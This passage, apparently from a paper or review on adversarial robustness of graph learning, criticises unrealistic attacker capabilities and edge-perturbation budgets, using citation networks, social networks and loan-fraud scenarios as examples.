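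The attacker in these tests can also make changes that few real attackers could. On a citation network, the attacker may add or delete a link between two published papers, whereas someone submitting a new paper controls only that paper's references. On a social network, a fraudster can open several accounts and link them to one another, but can't remove friendships between strangers.

The budgets are not based on any application either. A lender could estimate how many contacts a dishonest applicant can acquire and at what price, and use that to limit the added links for each applicant. Neither a percentage of all edges nor half of a node's existing links corresponds to such a limit. The second budget allows no new contacts for an applicant who has only one.
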